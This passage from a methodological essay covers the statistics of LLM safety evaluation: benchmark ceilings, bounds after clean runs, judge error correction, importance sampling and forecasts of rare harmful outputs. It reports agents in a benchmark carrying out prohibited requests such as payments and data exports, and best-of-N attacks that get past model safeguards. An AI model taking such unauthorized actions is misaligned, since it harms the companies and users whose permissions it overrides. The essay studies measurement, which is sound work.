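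| 1 | 50 → 27 | 0.30 | 78 → 65 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 50 → 12 | 0.37 | 78 → 50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 50 → 5 | 0.51 | 78 → 35 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 50 → 2 | 0.78 | 78 → 22 | 0.41 |

If training raises the model's level by 4 logits, the information from the narrow suite falls from 25 to 1.8. The variances before and after training are then 0.04 and 0.57, and the standard error of the estimated rise is the square root of their sum, 0.78. The information from the wide suite is about 12 before and after training, because some items lie close to the model's level wherever it is between 0 and 4. Each variance is then 0.083, and the standard error is 0.41.

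The narrow suite measures small changes near its own difficulty more precisely than the wide suite does. It can detect a rise of about 0.8 logits with 80% power, while the wide suite needs a rise of about 1.1. For a rise of 0.5, the wide suite would need 190 items to match the narrow suite's precision. Above a rise of about 2.2 logits, the wide suite is more precise, and for a rise of 4 the narrow suite would need about 370 items to match it.

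Even for the rise of 4 logits, a developer with the narrow suite would have little doubt that the model had improved, but would be much less certain by how much. A typical 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 5.5 logits, which corresponds to a 12- to 250-fold fall in the odds of a harmful response. With the wide suite, the range would be 25 to 120. The true factor is 55. A developer using the narrow suite could easily misrank this intervention against another worth 3 logits.

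Nearly all of the narrow suite's error in this case comes from the second test, of the trained model. Even unlimited responses from the untrained model would reduce the error only from 0.78 to 0.75, while drawing four responses per item from the trained model would reduce it to 0.43. So a developer who sees the harmful-output rate fall sharply should spend any remaining budget on more responses from the trained model.

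A narrow suite can also measure a large change precisely. If all 100 items had b = 2, halfway between the two safety levels, the standard error for a rise of 4 would be 0.44, almost as low as with the wide suite. But to choose that difficulty, the developer would have to know in advance roughly how safe the model would be after training.

### When the trained model has no harmful responses

The standard error of 0.78 understates the uncertainty of the narrow suite's estimate, because the formula is an approximation that works well only with a reasonable number of both safe and harmful responses. The trained model has a 1.8% chance of a harmful response on each item, so it has a 16% chance of giving no harmful responses on 100 items. The estimated log-odds of a safe response are then infinite, and so is the estimated rise.

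The other likely results also give estimates that are far apart. One harmful response, which happens 30% of the time, gives an estimate of θ = 4.6 for the trained model. Two give 3.9 and three give 3.5. A single response therefore moves the estimate by 0.4 to 0.7 logits, and going from one harmful response to none makes it infinite. On the wide suite, a model at θ = 4 practically never gets a perfect score, because it still responds harmfully to the hardest items most of the time.

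Items with higher discrimination make estimates of small rises more precise, but they also make perfect scores more likely after large rises. If the items in the narrow suite had a discrimination of 2, the standard error for a rise of 0.5 would fall from 0.29 to 0.15, but after a rise of 4 the model would have a 97% chance of giving no harmful responses. A suite optimised to separate current models can therefore be almost useless for measuring a much safer one.

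The developer can still put a lower bound on the improvement after a perfect score, but this requires different methods. Another common solution is to add a prior, an assumption about where models lie on the scale, made before seeing their responses. A prior makes every estimate finite, but near the ceiling it can also determine the estimate.

### Does fitting the curve restore resolution at the ceiling?

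Spagliardi and colleagues found that the 67 models at the ceiling of Anthropic Red Team had fitted safety levels from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, 19 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimates also varied widely. The pattern was similar but smaller on SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 items. No model scored above 95% on the other three benchmarks.

The researchers conclude that the fitted estimates distinguish models more finely where raw scores saturate. But the estimates for models that score 95.7% and 99.9% differ by nearly five units, and most of that gap comes from converting percentages to log-odds. The log-odds of the two scores are 3.1 and 6.9, a difference of 3.8 without any information about individual items. The raw scores also distinguish these models without a fitted curve, because one gave 43 harmful responses in 1,000 and the other gave one.

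When every model takes the same items, the estimate of θ under the two-parameter curve depends on a model's responses only through a weighted count of the safe ones, with each item's discrimination as its weight. Whether the model failed on hard or easy items makes no difference if their discriminations are equal. This limits how much the fit can add, and it is probably why the fitted estimates put models in almost the same order as the raw scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks.

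The standard errors determine whether the estimates can separate the very safest models, but Spagliardi and colleagues do not report them for individual models. Near the ceiling, P(1 − P) is almost equal to 1 − P, so the total information is roughly a²h, where h is the number of harmful responses. The standard error of θ is therefore about 1/(a√h).

The table applies this to 1,000 identical items with a = 1 and b = 0. The real dialogues differ in both respects, so the values are illustrative. The last two columns add the prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

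| Harmful responses in 1,000 | θ without a prior | SE without a prior | θ with the prior | SE with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.1 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | infinite | none | 5.2 | 0.40 |

Without a prior, the estimates for the models with one and three harmful responses are 1.1 units apart. That is a wide gap, but its standard error is 1.2, so the order of the two models is still very uncertain. The formula that Balkır and colleagues use for pairs of models gives 83% confidence that the model with one harmful response is safer, well below the 95% they require before ranking one model above another.

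The prior hardly affects the estimate for the model with 43 harmful responses, but it lowers the estimate for the model with one harmful response by 1.8 units. It also makes the estimates look more precise than the data alone would allow. For the model with no harmful responses, the data set no upper limit on θ, yet the formula gives a standard error of 0.40. The prior contributes as much information as four well-placed items, so the reported error can never exceed 1, even if the test provides no information. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 would move that model's estimate from 5.2 to 7.1 with the same responses.

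This prior also fits the models on Anthropic Red Team badly. It places about 12% of models above a safety level of 1.19, but at least 87% of the fitted estimates are above that level. In a before-and-after comparison, the prior biases the estimated improvement downward. It has little influence on the estimate for the untrained model, which is usually near the middle of the scale, but it pulls the estimate for the trained model back toward the middle. For a model that goes from 50 harmful responses to two on the narrow suite of 100 items, the estimated improvement is 3.9 logits without the prior and 3.0 with it.

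The checks that Spagliardi and colleagues ran don't establish whether the finer ranking is real. The fitted curves reproduce how often models respond safely to each item, with a typical error of 0.8 percentage points on Anthropic Red Team, but the researchers point out that this compares the curves with the data they were fitted to. They also tested shorter versions of the benchmarks on models left out of the fit, but they compared the results with raw scores on the full benchmarks, and those scores have the same ceiling. A more direct test would be to split the dialogues at random into two halves, estimate θ separately from each, and see whether the safest models rank in the same order in both.

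Fitting the curve is still useful because it gives more weight to the items that separate models best. But it can't make up for the harmful responses that a suite of easy items fails to elicit.

### A benchmark that ran into its ceiling

Zhao and Lin (2026) had to redesign an experiment in *DEPUTYBENCH* because of this problem. Their benchmark tests agents that handle requests inside fictional companies, such as approving a payment or exporting customer data. The agent has to work out from the company's records whether the requester has permission, and it counts as unsafe if it carries out a prohibited request. Across 561 such runs per model, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each took only five prohibited actions, while the least safe of the 12 models took 209.

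In a follow-up on 29 new tasks, Zhao and Lin tested whether explicitly reminding an agent to check permissions made it safer. They dropped Astra and Sol before looking at any pilot results because both were already near the ceiling, and added two weaker models from ByteDance's Seed family. The pilot's safety results were still near the ceiling and varied little. Their preregistered rule for choosing the sample size called for one round of runs, and they ran two.

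When rates are near the ceiling, choosing the number of runs from their variance alone can easily give too few. The rates vary little there, so a small sample gives a precise estimate in percentage points, but each run adds little information about the safety level.

The follow-up results have the same weakness. In the task version that required agents to combine several records, the reminder raised the safe-response rate from 94.0% to 96.3%. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.6 to 5.2 percentage points, well within the precision Zhao and Lin had aimed for. Converted to log-odds from the same starting rate, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 logits. The results are therefore consistent with the reminder having no effect and with it removing nearly nine out of ten harmful actions.

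The two Seed models took 60 of the 69 prohibited actions in the follow-up, and Gemini 4 took none in 232 runs. On the tasks that combined records, Seed 2.1 Turbo, the least safe model, was safe in 72% of runs without the reminder and 90% with it. This result is only suggestive, because it is one comparison among many and rests on 58 runs per condition. But Seed 2.1 Turbo had the most room to improve, and an equal shift in Gemini 4 would not have shown in the results.

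Zhao and Lin struggled to make the tasks harder. When they removed labels such as "confidential" and moved the deciding facts into ordinary records, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 still stopped all 34 hardened requests. Later development rounds added larger records, longer workflows and conflicting sources of authority, but Gemini 4 took no prohibited action in 56 runs. In the last of these rounds, it succeeded on 21 of 26 pairs of prohibited and legitimate requests, and all five failures were on the legitimate side. The added complexity made the work harder to complete but did not raise b, which increases only when it becomes harder to behave safely. No model has yet been formally tested on a further set of 14 harder tasks.

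Removing evidence worked better in a separate experiment, where Zhao and Lin ran the same 27 tasks in two forms. The company's records showed that the requester lacked permission in one form, while the deciding record was missing in the other, and a safe agent should have held back or asked for verification.

| Model | Prohibited actions when records showed no permission | Restricted actions when the record was missing |
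|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0 of 81 | 2 of 162 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 1 of 81 | 17 of 162 |
| Gemini 4 | 1 of 81 | 18 of 162 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 81 | 24 of 162 |

These four models were indistinguishable on the first form, but their rates on the second ranged from 1.2% to 14.8%. Four privacy tasks produced 61 of the 100 restricted actions across all six models tested, so the counts overstate the number of independent observations behind the comparison. Acting without evidence may also be a separate weakness from acting against it, in which case the second form measures a different trait and is not just a harder test of the same one. Either way, a developer who had tested only the first form would have had no basis for ranking these models.

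## Harmful-output rates close to zero

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 30 of 300 items before a safety intervention and to none of them afterwards. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for the second run, which would mean the rate is known exactly. But a model that responds harmfully 0.3% of the time would also give no harmful responses to 300 independent items in about 40% of runs, so the developer needs an upper bound on the rate.

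### What a clean run rules out

If every response has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability of no harmful responses in n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.99%. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, is 1.2%. A single harmful response in 300 would raise the one-sided bound to 1.6%.

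A fall from 10% to 1% or less is at least a tenfold reduction. The starting rate also has random error, but allowing for it lowers the minimum reduction only slightly, from a factor of 10 to 9.5. If the true reduction is by a factor R, each harmful response in the two runs has a chance of about R/(1 + R) of coming from the first run. The chance that all 30 come from the first run is [R/(1 + R)]³⁰, which equals 5% when R = 9.5.

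The developer can therefore claim that training reduced the rate of harmful responses at least about tenfold, but not that it eliminated them. Showing a hundredfold reduction from the same starting rate would require about 3,000 clean responses, and a thousandfold reduction would require 30,000. If the suite was already easy for the untrained model, the developer can claim much less. For example, if the first run had only 6 harmful responses in 300, the same clean second run would show only that the rate fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

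The bound is weaker when items are related. Suppose the 300 items are 30 families of ten paraphrases. If all ten paraphrases in a family always had the same outcome, the suite would amount to 30 independent items and the bound would be 9.5%, barely below the starting rate. With a correlation of 0.3 within families, the bound is 2.3% under the beta-binomial model described below, in which each family has its own harmful-output rate. This supports only a fourfold reduction.

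Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against the common shortcut of putting the effective number of items into the exact formula. In this example, the effective number is 81 and the shortcut gives 3.6%. The usual correction for families describes the variance of a rate and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures.

When a test samples several responses per prompt, the share of prompts that fail can differ from the share of responses that fail. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the researchers sampled five responses per prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses but counted failures by prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per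 response from the published figures.

### False alarms hide the effect

A judge can miss harmful responses, and it can also mark safe ones as harmful. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of safe responses that it marks as harmful. The expected observed rate is

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If a judge has sensitivity s = 95% and false-positive rate f = 1%, and an intervention lowers the true harmful-output rate from 10% to 0.2%, the observed rate falls from 10.4% to 1.2%. A fiftyfold reduction therefore appears to be about ninefold, and a log-odds shift of 4.0 logits appears to be 2.3. An intervention that removed every harmful response would still leave an observed rate of 1%, an apparent 10.4-fold reduction.

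When harmful outputs are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the estimated rate more than the harmful responses it misses do, because almost all the responses are safe. Among 1,000 responses from the trained model, the judge would flag about 12, about 10 of them wrongly. If the judge misses one harmful response in five, the upper bound on the harmful-output rate after 300 clean responses rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

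If the developer knows s and f, solving the equation for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, it recovers the true rate of 0.2%, since (1.188% − 1%)/0.94 = 0.2%. When the true rate is near zero, however, the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a slight error in f can change the estimate greatly.

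| False-alarm rate used in the correction | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 0.73% | 14-fold |
| 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.20% | 50-fold |
| 1.1% | 9.9% | 0.09% | 106-fold |
| 1.2% | 9.8% | below zero | undefined |

Even a fairly large calibration study would leave all four values of f plausible. If people label 1,000 responses as safe and the judge flags 10 of them as harmful, the 95% interval for f runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. Real calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, calibrated GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of items that it had to classify as similar or not. It wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 9%. An estimate this imprecise may be good enough to correct a harmful-output rate of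 30%, but it is useless for correcting a rate of 1%.

Using one calibration for both models adds another risk. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used error rates from a shared calibration to correct a comparison of two models on biology questions. The judge was much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, so the correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

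Safety training changes how a model writes, so the judge's error rates could easily change too. Suppose the trained model refuses more plainly and the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. A developer who still corrects for a 1% false-alarm rate would estimate a harmful-output rate of −0.3%.

Fiedler proposes checking that s − f, known as Youden's J, is large and similar for both models. This check is sensible because the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², but it isn't enough when the true rate is near zero. In the example, J is 0.94, close to its maximum of 1, yet the correction is still unstable because f is five times the true rate.

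*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference instead. People label a random subset of the responses, and the developer uses the judge's average error on that subset to correct the judge's score on the whole set. This avoids assuming fixed error rates, but if the true harmful-output rate is 0.2%, a random subset of 100 responses contains no harmful ones 82% of the time.

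When the judge flags few responses, the simplest way to remove false alarms is to have people review every flagged response. In the example, they would review about 12 of 1,000 responses and remove almost all the false alarms. This doesn't catch harmful responses the judge missed, so the developer still needs to estimate the judge's sensitivity, preferably using harmful responses similar to those the trained model still produces.

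### More responses to each item

Sampling more responses per item can reveal failures that a single run misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only the most likely word at each step, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 63.9%.

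These percentages count requests that drew at least one harmful response, so they are not harmful-output rates. A request counts even if only one of 10,000 attempts produced a harmful response. The percentages do show that sampling more responses per request can reveal differences between models that look identical on a single run.

Sampling more responses per item can replace adding new items only if items in the domain have similar failure rates. If the model always fails on one item in 100 and never fails on the rest, a random suite of 100 items will contain no failing item 37% of the time, however many responses are sampled per item.

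Sampling 10,000 responses to 313 requests takes more than three million responses per model. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version of it, sampled responses from that version, and weighted each harmful response by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce a harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a failure, while safe responses count as zero. The average over all sampled responses estimates the original model's rate of harmful responses. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

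The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers often don't. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every kind of harmful response that the original can. The method estimates how often the judge would flag a response, so when harmful responses are very rare, false alarms can still make up most of the estimate.

Each estimate also applies to only one wording. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimated chance was 19%. A very precise result on a narrow set of prompts can therefore be a poor predictor of how often the model responds harmfully to the same requests in other words.

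### Modelling how failure rates vary between items

The beta-binomial model gives each item its own probability x of drawing a harmful response, rather than assuming that all items have the same failure rate. It assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β). The developer samples several responses per item, counts the harmful ones, and finds the α and β that make the counts most likely.

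The fitted curve can then predict the results of more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, showed that the share of requests that have produced no harmful response after N attempts falls roughly as N to the power −α when N is large. If 30% of requests have produced none after 100 attempts and α = 0.3, about 15% should have produced none after 1,000. In their experiments with attacks on models' safeguards, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

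That accuracy came from attacks that often succeeded, whereas a well-trained model may produce no failures. If every count is zero, the best-fitting beta distribution has an average rate of zero, so the fit adds nothing to the observed counts. With one or two failures, the estimated shape depends almost entirely on those items. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one attack, and may change if the requests or the attack change.

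In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of beta distributions to results on mathematics and science questions. The model was more accurate than a simple calculation from each question's success rate when predicting results for more attempts than the researchers had used. Once they had as many attempts as the prediction covered, a direct estimate was more accurate. With 30 questions and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, far too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.2%.

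### Extrapolating from the worst items

Another approach uses only the few items that come closest to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's probability p of producing a given harmful behaviour, even when no sampled response had shown it, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score becomes a straight line at high scores. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

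On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases, each cutting it by a third, bring it to 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues used as few as 100 queries to forecast the behavior of the worst query among up to 90,000. The queries requested instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast probability of a harmful output for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Such forecasts can't be used to confirm a fiftyfold reduction unless the errors before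 and after training largely cancel.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. That probability can be much lower than the chance of any harmful answer. Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. That test covered only substances for which none of 100 queries produced a harmful answer half the time or more.

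The forecasts depend on the assumptions that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the test already includes enough of the upper tail for the straight line to hold. The first assumption is a serious problem for a narrow suite, because its ten worst items indicate how bad the worst of many similar items might be, but not how the model handles a different kind of request.

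Angell and colleagues applied the same branch of statistics to 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests. They randomly assigned 30% to a test set and used it to predict the worst cases in the rest quite accurately. But if they split individual paraphrases, as their description suggests, the test set included other paraphrases of nearly every request in the rest, so few of those requests were really unseen.

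### Is there a rate below which testing is pointless?

Kaur argues that below some harm rate, no affordable benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety through a clean run. The argument compares two hypotheses. Either the model's harmful-output rate is p, or it is a fraction r of p, with r = 0.5 for most of the calculations. A clean run of n independent responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

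Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ exp[−np(1 − r)].

A value of 1 means the run is no evidence at all. For 520 responses and p = 1%, Λ is 0.07, so a clean run makes the higher rate much less believable. For p = 0.1%, it is 0.77. The rarer the harm, the less surprising its absence, and the more responses a developer needs:

| Higher rate (p) | Clean responses needed to halve its odds | Needed to cut its odds tenfold |
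|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

If a developer can collect at most N responses, a run with no harmful outputs can reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were only if the harmful-output rate is at least about −ln τ/[N(1 − r)]. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 responses, so halving the odds requires a rate above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

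The mathematics is correct and, as Kaur acknowledges, follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. The choice of r = 0.5 matters little, since testing the higher rate against complete elimination (r = 0) only halves the number of responses needed. The limit of 100,000 responses is less certain, because Angell and colleagues generated over three million responses from each of their models. But those responses came from only 313 requests, so they can't be treated as responses to three million independent requests.

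More importantly, the argument covers only tests that count failures among ordinary responses. Importance sampling deliberately produces failures and calculates how rare they would normally be. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it gave usable estimates from 500 samples, whereas a run with no failures needs almost 14,000 responses to halve the odds. Kaur says that a method whose sample requirement rises more slowly than 1/p could move the boundary, and importance sampling appears to do so for individual prompts. Its accuracy at much lower rates is unproven, because the researchers checked it against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to verify a probability of one in a billion.

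Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated rare failure rates across many prompts without access to the tested model's weights. Their method starts with random prompts and keeps those with the most severe responses, say the top 10%. It then searches for more prompts with responses at least that severe, again keeps the top 10%, and repeats. If 40% of the resulting prompts pass the final threshold after three such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500.

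Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long outputs with as few as 200 evaluations. Length is easy to score by degree, whereas a judge that only marks responses safe or harmful would provide no intermediate scores to guide the search. The prompts were also artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that the probabilities don't estimate rates in ordinary use.

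Neither method has measured a very rare rate of harmful responses across realistic requests, so Kaur's limit still applies to the claim that users and regulators care about most. A targeted search for failures can provide stronger evidence than a clean benchmark result, but only if it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one search that finds nothing divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If the search found failures in 90% of both, finding nothing would not change the odds. Harder items can also produce enough failures to count, but the failure rate on those items is not the rate on the original suite.

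## Effects that change with item difficulty

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 50% of the items in a narrow suite before training and to 12% afterwards, a shift of 2 logits. On items 3 logits harder, the model gives harmful responses 95% of the time before training. If training shifts those items by 2 logits as well, the rate falls to 73%. But if the shift shrinks by half a logit for every logit of difficulty, it is 0.5 logits on the harder items, and the rate falls only to 92%. A suite whose items are all equally hard gives the same results in both cases.

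### A separate effect for each item

Statisticians who analyse randomised trials have a model for effects that vary between items. For a safety suite in which every item has a discrimination of 1, it becomes

log-odds of a safe response to item i = θ − bᵢ + T(δ + ζᵢ),

where T is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. The average effect over items is δ (delta), in logits. The item-specific effect, ζᵢ (zeta), is the amount by which the effect on item i departs from that average. The standard deviation of the item-specific effects is σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) is now their correlation with difficulty, not the correlation within families of items. If δ = 2 and σ = 1, training shifts about two-thirds of items by between 1 and 3 logits and makes the model less safe on about 2% of them. If ρ is negative, training helps less on harder items.

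Unequal discrimination alone can produce item-specific effects, because the same rise in safety level shifts more discriminating items further. Training can also produce them directly. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) list teaching to the test as one cause in education, where scores rise without a matching rise in ability. Similarly, if a developer trains on requests that resemble some of the suite's items, results on those items could improve without a matching rise in safety level.

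In a medical trial, the items are symptoms, and researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones. In a safety test, the items are prompts, the trained and untrained models correspond to the two groups, and repeated responses correspond to patients. Developers can test both models on the same item hundreds of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which medical researchers can't do with patients.

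The analogy fails in two ways. A thousand patients are a sample of people, but a thousand responses from one trained model all come from a single training run and can't show how another would turn out. The population of items is also much less clearly defined. Psychiatrists broadly agree on which symptoms could belong on a depression scale, but nobody has a list of the harmful requests that could belong in a suite.

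### Seventeen symptoms in 24 trials

Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, first tested the model on simulated trials. The trials had 300, 500 or 1,000 patients and 8, 12 or 20 items, with 3, 5 or 7 response categories per item. The true average effect was 0.20 logits, and σ was 0, 0.2 or 0.4. They generated 200 datasets for each combination and analysed each one twice, once assuming a constant effect and once allowing for item-specific effects.

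Both analyses estimated the average effect with little bias. But when effects varied between items, the constant-effect analysis gave standard errors up to 50% too small. It treated the items as fixed, although another draw of items would have given a different average effect. The other analysis gave standard errors that were about right.

They then analysed 24 real trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, with 5,313 patients whose doctors had rated 17 symptoms after six weeks. The drugs lowered the log-odds of a worse rating by an average of 0.20. The effects on individual symptoms had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average effect. Allowing for this variation raised the standard error of the average from 0.027 to 0.052. For a similar symptom not on the scale, the 95% prediction interval for the effect ran from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs might make such a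 symptom worse.

The correlation between a symptom's location (how common it was) and the drugs' effect was about −0.5. Negative effects are improvements, so more common symptoms tended to improve more. In a safety suite, a common symptom corresponds to a hard item, meaning one that often draws harmful responses. The same pattern there would mean that training tended to work better on harder items.

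Difficulty was probably not the cause, however. Six of the 17 symptoms, including depressed mood and guilt, form a subscale of core symptoms. The average effect was −0.38 logits on those six and −0.11 on the other eleven. Once the statistical model included this difference, the correlation fell almost to zero and the variance in item-specific effects fell by half. A safety suite could mislead in the same way if its hardest items all used role-play and training mainly taught the model to resist role-play. The developer would then have no grounds to expect the same gains on items that are hard for other reasons.

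The developer also cannot assume a typical value of ρ. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues found correlations from nearly −1 to nearly +1 in 75 datasets from 48 trials in education, economics and health. The pattern was fairly stable within an intervention. A programme in Ghana produced its largest gains on the easiest questions in mathematics, English and the local language, while an American reading programme helped more with harder content.

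These patterns can make an intervention seem to work better for some test-takers than others. Suppose safety training works only on easy items. A fairly unsafe model fails many of these, so its score improves a lot, while a safer model already passes them and improves little. The developer might conclude from total scores that the training only works on unsafe models. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, showed that total scores cannot separate the two explanations but item-level results can. In a trial of a reading programme for second-grade pupils, any apparent difference in benefit between pupils of higher and lower initial ability came from the programme's larger or smaller effects on easier items.

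Education researchers tend to find larger effects on tests they wrote themselves than on independent ones. Gilbert and Soland (2024), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences*, analysed 45 effects from 30 studies and found that this gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.15 standard deviations once they accounted for σ and for the correlation between effects and item easiness. Developers who write their own safety suites may have a similar bias, but we can't infer its size from the gap in education.

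### Why extra responses stop helping

If V is the variance of the estimated effect under a constant-effect model and n is the number of items, the standard error that allows for item-specific effects is

SE = √(V + σ²/n).

For the antidepressant trials, σ² is 0.034 and n is 17, and the formula reproduces the increase in the standard error from 0.027 to 0.052. Adding patients reduces V but not σ²/n. In the most extreme of the 75 datasets, allowing for item-specific effects more than quadrupled the standard error.

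For a safety suite, the correction matters most when the developer draws many responses per item. In the earlier example of 100 equally hard items and a shift of 2 logits, the correction with σ = 1 raises the constant-effect standard error only from 0.37 to 0.38 with one response per item, but from 0.05 to 0.11 with 64. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) reports the same problem in simulated tests with 500 people and 20 items, where the constant-effect model continued to omit this source of error as the tests became more informative.

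Like data noise, this error matters only for claims about similar items. For the three honeypots of Kutasov and colleagues, a σ of 1 would add a standard error of 0.58 logits to any claim about similar scenarios, and drawing more responses would not reduce it.

### The cost of predicting effects on harder items

To predict the effect on harder items, the developer can fit a straight line to the effects on the items in the suite. Let yᵢ be the total effect on item i, δ + ζᵢ, and suppose that these effects scatter around the line with standard deviation s. The least-squares slope is

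c = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)yᵢ / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²,

where b̄ is the average difficulty. The variance of the slope is s² divided by Σ(bᵢ − b̄)², which is the same as s²/[n Var(b)]. The predicted effect at a new difficulty b* is ȳ + c(b* − b̄), where ȳ is the average effect in the suite. The error in ȳ has variance s²/n and is uncorrelated with the error in the slope, so the two variances add up:

SE(b*) = s √{1/n + (b* − b̄)²/[n Var(b)]}.

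The second term grows with the square of the distance from the suite's average difficulty and shrinks as the items' difficulties spread out. If all the items are equally hard, Var(b) is zero and the slope cannot be estimated from the suite.

The table shows the standard error for 100 items with s = 1. This spread is plausible because a 2-logit rise in safety level would produce effects of 1 to 4 logits on items with discriminations between 0.5 and 2.

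| Distance of b* from the average difficulty | Difficulty SD 0.3 | Difficulty SD 0.75 | Difficulty SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 logit | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2 logits | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 3 logits | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

All three suites measure the average effect equally well at their own average difficulty. Three logits from that difficulty, the narrowest suite has more than four times the error of the widest and would need about 2,000 items to match it. These are errors in the average effect on items of difficulty b*. The effects on individual items would still vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

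Suppose again that the true shift is 2 logits at average difficulty and falls by half a logit for each additional logit of difficulty. If the point estimates equal the true values, the suite with a difficulty SD of 0.3 gives a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 2.5 logits for the shift on items 3 logits harder than average. This corresponds to a harmful-output rate of 62% to 99% on those items after training. With an SD of 1.5, the interval is 0.1 to 0.9 logits, which corresponds to a rate of 89% to 95%.

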